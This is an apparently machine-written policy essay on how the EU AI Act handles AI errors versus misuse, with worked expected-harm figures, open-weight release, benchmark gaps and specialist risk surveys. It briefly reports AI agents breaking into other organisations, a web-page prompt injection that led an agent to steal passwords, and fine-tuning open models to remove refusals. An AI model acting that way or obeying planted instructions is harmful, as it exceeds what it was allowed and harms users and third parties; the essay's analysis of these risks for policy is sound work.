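Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups want to carry out a catastrophic attack. Each tries once every two years, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a successful attack causes €20 billion of damage. The expected harm is €100 million a year, 25 times the loss from the benefits office. But the office harms thousands of people every year, while an attack succeeds about once every 200 years.

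Misuse does not always follow this pattern. Voice-cloning fraud involves many criminals, many attempts and fairly moderate losses, so its total losses vary less from year to year and would be easier to estimate if victims knew the voice was fake.

### Which terms does AI change?

In the first expression, automation mainly changes the number of cases and the error rate, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose the benefits office's staff used to get 2% of the 500,000 claims wrong, which cost claimants €8 million a year. Software that gets 1% wrong would halve that loss if the office still decided each claim once. But checks now cost so little that the office rechecks every claim monthly, so it makes 6 million decisions a year and 60,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake costs only €200, because the next check usually corrects it, claimants lose €12 million a year, which is €4 million more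 than they lost through the staff's mistakes.

A benefits office can count its decisions exactly and measure its error rate by rechecking a random sample. The harm from each error is harder to measure, since it includes debt, illness and lost homes as well as unpaid benefits. That harm also depends heavily on the rules around the software. The Dutch rule that could make a parent repay a whole year's benefit over a small missing payment would have been just as harsh if officials had picked the files by hand.

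AI could raise every term in the misuse expression. It might let less skilled people attempt an attack, make each attempt cheaper, improve the chance of success, or put larger targets within reach. To find out which of these effects matters most, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and compared the expected losses with and without the best AI of autumn 2025.

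Estimated losses were higher with AI in seven of the nine models. No single term explained the increase. The terms varied widely in importance between models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

Most of these estimates came from a language model playing the parts of five security experts. Nine human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the size of the losses than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other two quantities have no upper limit. They also expected far larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The researchers therefore advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

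Multiplying the terms also multiplies their uncertainty. In the invented catastrophic attack, suppose experts can only narrow their estimates to 3 to 30 willing groups, a success rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100 attempts, and a cost of €5 billion to €50 billion per success. The expected harm could then be anywhere from €750,000 to €7.5 billion a year.

More data would narrow that range only slowly. If AI made success five times as likely, the attack would happen about once in 40 years instead of once in 200. The chance of a decade without an attack would fall only from 95% to 78%, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence about whether AI had increased the danger. The benefits office, by contrast, could detect a fivefold rise in its error rate within weeks.

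### Why the AI Act regulates both uses and models

The harm done by a narrow system's errors depends largely on what the system is used for. A program that sorts holiday photos and one that sorts asylum claims might have the same error rate, but a mistake by the asylum program could send someone back to a country where they are in danger. Lawmakers could therefore list the sensitive uses and regulate those, without regulating the photo program.

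Even so, such a list is difficult to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which experts could not conclusively place in a risk category.

Rules on use are much weaker against deliberate harm, because the criminal is the one who would have to obey them. The law needs to bind someone who is likely to comply, and the model's provider is the obvious choice. The provider decides when to release a new capability, who can use it and which requests to refuse. A safeguard in the model can also protect every product built on it. In an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, a model might reproduce sensitive training data, and its provider can prevent this more reliably than the many companies that build agents on the model.

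However, the provider often does not know what those companies will connect the model to. The AI Act therefore requires providers to tell these companies about the model's capabilities and limits, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague, because a provider could meet it by describing a model's broad strengths and adding only general warnings.

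Some generative models are subject only to the rules on uses. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images is not general-purpose, even if its training exceeded the computing threshold in the Commission's guidelines.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise how the AI Act selects models for its strictest duties. They argue that a less advanced model can do widespread damage through discrimination and false information if many organisations use it. They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better because it selects platforms by reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

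The two expressions help to explain the disagreement. Computing power is a rough guide to a system's capability, which affects an attacker's chance of success and the damage from each attack. The number of users is a better guide to how many cases a system decides, and so to how many errors it makes. The AI Act's presumption, which is based on computing power, therefore suits the risk of biological weapons better than the risk of unfair lending. A threshold based on the number of users would miss a powerful model used by only a few hundred attackers.

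### Why open weights matter more for misuse

When developers find a flaw in a model that people have downloaded, they can publish a new version but cannot force anyone to install it. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' records would want the correction, but someone using it to write malware would want to keep the flawed version if the flaw was a missing safeguard.

Open weights can reduce harm from errors. A public body can keep the same version of a model for years, so the model's behaviour does not change when the supplier releases an update. Independent researchers can also test the model without the supplier's permission, which nobody outside the government could do with the Dutch SyRI system.

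Releasing a model's weights openly removes controls that a company could otherwise use against misuse. As Zhang explains, a company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious use, improve its filters and close accounts. People who download the weights can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The AI Act's recital on systemic risk therefore lists release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that affect such risk, according to the European Commission.

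Suppose a hosted model's safeguards stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the company released the weights, successful attacks could rise tenfold. But if attackers already had an equally good open model, the release would add very little risk. The first open model to reach a dangerous level of skill therefore adds much more risk than later models of similar skill.

That first release tends to come soon after the best closed models reach the same level. Zhang cites an estimate that open models are six months to a year behind. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Safeguards on hosted models may mostly delay misuse, which is still valuable if defenders use the time to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

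Open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's paperwork, but lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards by training it not to refuse requests takes far less, so someone who did this and published the result would probably escape a provider's duties, though criminal law could still apply.

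### A chatbot that scores benefit claims

Suppose a council uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate benefit claims for fraud. The chatbot is generative, but the danger is the familiar one of a wrong decision about an honest person, so the first expression applies. This use also falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, whatever technology the council chooses.

It is less clear who has to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material suggests that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

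If the provider did exclude them, the council may itself become the provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company whose employee screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot even though Microsoft has forbidden it. One lawyer calls the rule a "massive time bomb" because organisations could take on a provider's duties without realising it.

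Hacker and colleagues warn that errors in one popular general-purpose model can spread through hiring, lending and other fields at once. A council's own scoring program would not carry this risk. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 2% of applicants. If their methods are unrelated, almost everyone whom one bank wrongly refuses can borrow from another. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they may refuse the same people, who then cannot borrow from any of them, so the same error rate does much more harm.

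### Narrow systems that people misuse

TikTok's ranking system does only one job, but the network that promoted Călin Georgescu in Romania deliberately exploited it. Testing how accurately the system predicts what people will watch would not have revealed the weakness, because the network faked signs of interest. Testers would have had to imitate a hostile campaign to find it. TikTok can change its ranking at any time, so it has much more control than the developer of an open-weight model.

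Biology models are even harder to classify. ESM3 works only with proteins, but the main worry about it is rare, deliberate and potentially extreme harm. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* groups it with leading language models as general-purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that protein sequences could count as a language under the Commission's guidelines, which would bring the largest version of ESM3 under the general-purpose rules. That reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "language", and the risk is the same whether or not it is correct.

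### Agents that operate narrow tools

A specialised tool may seem fairly safe because only experts can use it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that novices are unlikely to succeed with biological tools, which require scientific knowledge and programming skill. A general-purpose system could choose the tool, run it and explain the results in plain language, allowing more people to attempt an attack with it. Separate tests of the tool and the general-purpose system could both miss this risk.

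The AI Act has a gap because companies that supply tools to agents are often neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the law relies mainly on contracts to make these companies share information about risks.

Agents also make it harder to distinguish error from misuse. In one case, attackers hid instructions in a web page that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its user's passwords and code. The user did nothing wrong, and the attackers didn't need a Google account. The July 2026 break-ins involved no malicious user, but the agents did the kind of damage a hacker does. The first expression can still describe such cases with an agent's runs in place of decisions, but the harm per error then grows with the agent's skill.

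Some harms can arise without an error or an attacker. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing programs colluded and raised margins at drivers' expense. Each program may have done exactly what its owner wanted, so an inspector who checked them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

### Choosing a remedy

The distinction between errors and misuse is most useful for choosing a remedy. Random checks, clear explanations and appeals can reduce the harm from wrong decisions, such as when an official wrongly accuses a claimant. Account checks and monitoring can stop fraudsters, but neither set of measures addresses both problems. The distinction is misleading if people assume that errors occur only in narrow systems and misuse only in generative ones.

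One system can cause losses through both its own errors and deliberate misuse. Suppose a bank's AI phone assistant handles 2 million calls a year and gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of them, costing customers an average of €20 each time. Those 10,000 errors cost customers €200,000. Suppose also that 50 gangs each try 400 times a year to trick the assistant into moving a customer's money. If they succeed in 1% of attempts and take €5,000 each time, they steal €1 million. If the bank tested only whether the assistant answered ordinary questions correctly, it would miss the larger loss.

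## Do the harms that regulators put first match the evidence?

The EU's Code of Practice puts weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation first. These are close to the harms that AI specialists rate as most severe, but other harms have more documented victims. Whether this order is a mistake depends on how much governments should do to prevent harms that have not happened yet.

### How specialists rank the harms

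*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI in autumn 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire separately, see everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets good arguments change people's minds without anyone deferring to the most famous participant. In this study, 214 people completed all three rounds.

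For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Participants did this once assuming nobody adds new safeguards, and once assuming governments and companies take cost-effective measures.

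| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much. The table's categories also only partly match the Code's. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines two of the Code's four risks, so the panel's scores don't show which of the two should come first. "False information" means errors that AI spreads by accident, which are closer to a chatbot's wrong answer than to the deliberate manipulation in the Code. A company also cannot detect a race between developers by testing its own model.

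The panel agreed less when each participant chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of participants chose them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for worry and twentieth for severity, perhaps because the severity scale, which is based mainly on deaths and financial losses, measures it poorly.

Participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases. On AI that pursues its own goals, some thought researchers had already demonstrated deceptive behaviour, while others doubted that current systems have goals at all. They all answered before the break-ins of July 2026 became public, which might have changed some of their views.

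The panel's probabilities look high. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues, who did not ask participants for a combined figure, warn against this calculation because one catastrophe could count under several risks. Estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments were much lower, at 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but they covered far worse events, such as one that kills 800 million people. The financial threshold for a catastrophe may also have raised the panel's figures. If participants added up losses over five years, scams that cost a little over $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe.

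The choice of participants could also have raised the numbers. They rated only risks in which they claimed expertise, and people who study a danger may be those who already think it is serious. Of the 826 people the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Although the results are good evidence of what specialists fear, they are weak evidence of how often those harms will happen.

### Do tests measure what the law asks about?

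Developers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code for companies to consider. Human experts labelled 597 questions to check the model's matches.

On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. None tested whether it could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

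The six benchmarks left out some tests that were already in use, such as SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic were using. A quiz is also a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself, since someone has to give it a computer and watch what it does. But outsiders can repeat common benchmarks more easily than other tests. UN India's *AI explained* notes that the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

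An American hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why outside checks matter. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

A public dashboard from September 2026 comes closer to what the Code specifies. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models on the Code's four main risks, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Because the published items may be in a model's training data, they reworded each one and placed it in a realistic work setting.

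When companies were scored on their models' worst answer to each item, Anthropic received 73.5 out of 100 (B+), OpenAI 67.5 (B) and Google 50.9 (C). Mistral, the only European company among the nine, received 17.9 (F+). Every model scored 15 to 37 points higher when all its answers counted. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. The worst-case score is the better guide to misuse because attackers can keep trying.

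The manipulation grades are the least reliable. A human checker found that 83% of the rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Seven of the nine companies also got their lowest grade on manipulation.

### Refusing is not the same as being unable

These grades mainly reflect how a model responds to harmful requests, not whether it could carry them out. A model that answers every question about weapons could get a very poor grade even if it lacked the skill to help an attacker. Refusing almost everything could earn a skilled model a much better grade, but it could still become dangerous once someone gets around its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused most requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's tests, yet took over AISI's hardest simulated network with its safeguards off.

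The dashboard lets users combine the two measures:

*score = s<sup>1−w</sup> × (100 − c)<sup>w</sup>*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's general capability on a scale of 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. Only behaviour counts at *w* = 0, and only lack of ability counts at *w* = 1.

Suppose is unnecessary here because the example can be stated directly. On behaviour alone, a hypothetical model that is well behaved and capable (*s* = 90, *c* = 70) scores 90, while one that is badly behaved and weak (*s* = 40, *c* = 20) scores 40. With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the first model scores lower than the second, by 52 to 57.

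Neither ranking is wrong, because one measures how well a company restrains its model and the other also accounts for what happens if the restraint fails. But *c* comes from a general intelligence index, which is a poor measure of skill in virology or hacking. A regulator would learn more from separate results for what the model can do without safeguards and how long the safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

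### Dramatic harms and everyday errors

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code neglects fundamental rights. It lists discrimination and false answers as things a company should consider, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. They attribute this to the negotiations, in which some participants wanted to focus on extreme dangers and others on harms that already affect vulnerable people.

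A count of known victims supports the critics. The Dutch benefits scandal alone harmed tens of thousands of people, whereas nobody is known to have used AI in a biological attack. Defenders of the Code can point out that it also requires an open-ended search for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues reply that this indirect route leaves it uncertain whether companies or the AI Office will take such risks seriously.

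A stronger defence is that a longer list in the Code would not have helped the Dutch parents. The Dutch risk model was not a general-purpose model, and neither was the British Post Office's Horizon software. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which are meant for systems like the Dutch one. That delay is better evidence than anything in the Code that Europe gives everyday errors a low priority.

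Another defence is that governments can compensate people for a wrong decision but cannot undo an epidemic. This is a good reason to act earlier against epidemics, but it does not justify neglecting wrong decisions, since compensation could not give Dutch parents or British postmasters back the years they lost.

### Must a systemic risk be new?

The AI Act says that a systemic risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read this phrase:

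- The kind of harm occurs only with the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with hacking or propaganda.
- The harm is significantly more likely or more severe with the most advanced models. This covers biological weapons if newer models give attackers much more help.
- The harm comes from any ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models have it too. This would cover discrimination and invented facts.

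They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. Oddly, under that reading, the risk of false answers may not count as systemic even if far more people rely on the answers, because newer models tend to invent facts less often. The evidence on discrimination is mixed, since some studies find less open bias in larger models and others find more hidden bias.

The definition also changes as the technology improves. When a better model appears, last year's best may no longer count as one of the most advanced, although it is as dangerous as before. This matters most for open-weight models, which trail the leading models by some months. A downloadable model could reach GPT-6 Astra's level of hacking skill just when that level stops being exceptional. The Act's computing threshold limits the problem because it stays fixed unless the Commission changes it.

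There are sensible reasons to regulate only some models. With a clear threshold, companies know whether the rules apply to them, small firms avoid the burden, and a small regulator can concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons, but they want the law to define which risks are systemic separately from which companies must deal with them, so that nobody mistakes a practical limit for a finding that weaker models are safe. They would also drop the requirement that a risk affect the EU market, which suits bank failures better than damage to people's rights.

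### Malicious and military uses

*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, checked the AI Act against nine malicious uses of AI. It found extensive rules for only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partly covers disinformation, abusive content, fraud and hacking. It barely covers biological and chemical weapons, AI agents built to be destructive, autonomous weapons, or the concentration of power.

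That assessment is somewhat harsh because it treats the duties on systemic risk as generic, although the Code names biological weapons and loss of control. It also predates the ban on tools that digitally undress people in images, which filled one of the gaps it identified.

Real Instituto Elcano gives the best reply to its own criticism when it notes that making a biological weapon, defrauding a pensioner and breaking into a hospital's network were crimes before AI, so the Act did not need to forbid them again. Regulators would also need mass surveillance to check how private individuals use AI. The think tank answers that AI makes these crimes easier and more tempting, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer people. It also warns that other countries could copy the Act without the EU laws that fill its gaps, though that would not make Europeans less safe.

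The Act excludes military uses because defence is the responsibility of the member states, not because anyone found these uses safe. The Delphi panel's category of weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons, so the Act does not cover part of what the specialists rated most severe.

### Should governments wait for proof?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work, but those that wait for firm evidence may act too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities and that clear evidence may come too late to act on. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait". The warnings from Bengio and colleagues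 and the UN panel are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio led the first review and co-signed a message on the release of the second.

Sceptics reply that rules cost money from the first day, so anyone who proposes a costly one should first show that AI adds to the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect people to remain in control of AI. They argue that, if they are right, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. For instance, letting only a few companies build powerful models would increase the concentration of power that the Delphi panel feared.

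Recent evidence partly supports each side. The Code named loss of control as a risk in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. But tailoring arguments to individuals made very little difference in the largest experiment, although many people had feared that AI would sway voters this way.

The answer depends partly on what a particular rule costs. In the previous section's invented example of a catastrophic attack, the expected harm ranged from €750,000 to €7.5 billion a year. A rule that halved it would be worth between €375,000 and €3.75 billion. A reporting duty that did this for €300,000 would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimate. A licensing system that also halved the harm but cost €1 billion would pay for itself only if the expected harm were above €2 billion.

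Duties to test models and report incidents also produce some of the missing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal in itself. The rules need testing too. More than 40 AI frameworks and sets of guidelines already exist, according to UN India, but hardly anyone checks whether they work.

Caution makes most sense where a mistake can't be undone. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, whereas the EU could postpone its high-risk rules when they proved hard to apply. Briefly delaying a release so that outsiders can test the model therefore requires less proof of danger than banning it permanently.

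### Resilience

Some researchers would put less weight on predicting which model is dangerous and more on limiting the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect it to do so only as fast as people and organisations change. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues distinguish between measures that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. A DNA supplier that checks its customers can prevent an attack from starting. A hospital that patches its computers quickly is harder to break into, and one with good backups can restore its files without paying a ransom.

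Such measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI, so a government can justify many of them without settling how much AI adds to the risk. However, backups can restore files but can't make stolen secrets private again, and a contagious virus could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine.

The Delphi panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's harms, but gave most of the responsibility for preventing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Resilience measures, however, leave much of the work to hospitals, DNA suppliers and families, who have to learn that a familiar voice may be fake. Governments could use liability or compulsory insurance, which Saeri and colleagues mention for this purpose, to make developers bear some of the costs that now fall on the public.
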